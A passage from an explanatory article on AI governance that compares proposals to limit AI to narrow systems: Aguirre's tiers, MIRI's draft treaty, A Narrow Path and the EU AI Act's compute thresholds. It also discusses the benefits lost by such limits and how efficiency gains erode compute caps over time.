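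Aguirre doesn't treat narrowness as sufficient. He would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were both narrow and passive.

#### Draft treaties

MIRI published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². An international body could make exceptions for fields it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, so the draft identifies narrow AI by its purpose. A government that wanted a general model could apply for a medical exception and train on a broad mixture of text, since a medical system that talks to patients would plausibly need one. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine the data and test the finished model on subjects other than medicine.

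A developer who stays below the thresholds needs no exception. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if efficiency triples each year, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors would then have to find clusters about a tenth of the size.

*A Narrow Path*, another proposal, would put all frontier development under a single international organisation and use outright bans instead of tiers. This would leave less room to argue about how narrow a system is. Aguirre endorses it too, but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

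#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, has no category for narrow AI. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Those duties don't apply to a model for one task, but a product that uses it may still be classed as high-risk, for instance if it selects job applicants.

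In its 2025 guidelines on the EU AI Act, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A large model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and its developer has to notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them.

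Developers estimate their own computing use, though the Commission can demand information and test models itself. The simplest way for a developer to avoid the rules is to train models more efficiently. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, an ability that needed 10²⁵ operations when the Act came into force would need about 4 × 10²² by December 2026, which is below even the lower threshold. The Commission can change the thresholds and designate individual models, but it has to notice those models first. Developers gain little under the Act by removing abilities from a general model, because the extra duties depend on whether the model is general, not on how many subjects it lacks.

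Aguirre's main criticism is that the Act restricts the sale and use of AI in Europe but not its development elsewhere, and that it exempts military systems. Even a perfect definition of narrowness would not close these gaps.

### Lost benefits and the problem of enforcement

Epoch AI notes that some people expect automated AI research to cause human extinction, while others expect it to eliminate most cancers or compress a century of technological progress into a decade. A rule that keeps AI narrow would give up or delay those benefits. General models also produced the mathematical results of 2026, which might have taken much longer with only narrow systems.

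Aguirre replies that scientists with good narrow tools could achieve most of what people want. AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing to train as GPT-4. He concedes that cures would take longer and that this is a real drawback, but argues that almost everyone will still benefit if people wait until general AI is safe, whereas a catastrophe can't be undone. His argument is weakest for people who die waiting for a cure, who would get nothing. How much delay is acceptable depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and disagreements about limits are mostly about that likelihood.

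The other objection is that limits can't hold for long. Aguirre expects caps on computing power to become harder to maintain, and perhaps irrelevant, as methods improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

At the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume, one H100 performs about 10²² operations in a year. By a rough calculation, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would come within that chip's reach in about four years if the number of operations needed fell to a tenth each year, eight years if it fell to a third and 13 if it halved. Better chips would shorten these periods. The periods would be longer if small training runs benefit less from new methods, or if a cap slows the research behind those methods. Aguirre argues that caps would give people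 time to develop better controls, and on these figures that might be anything from a few years to more than a decade.
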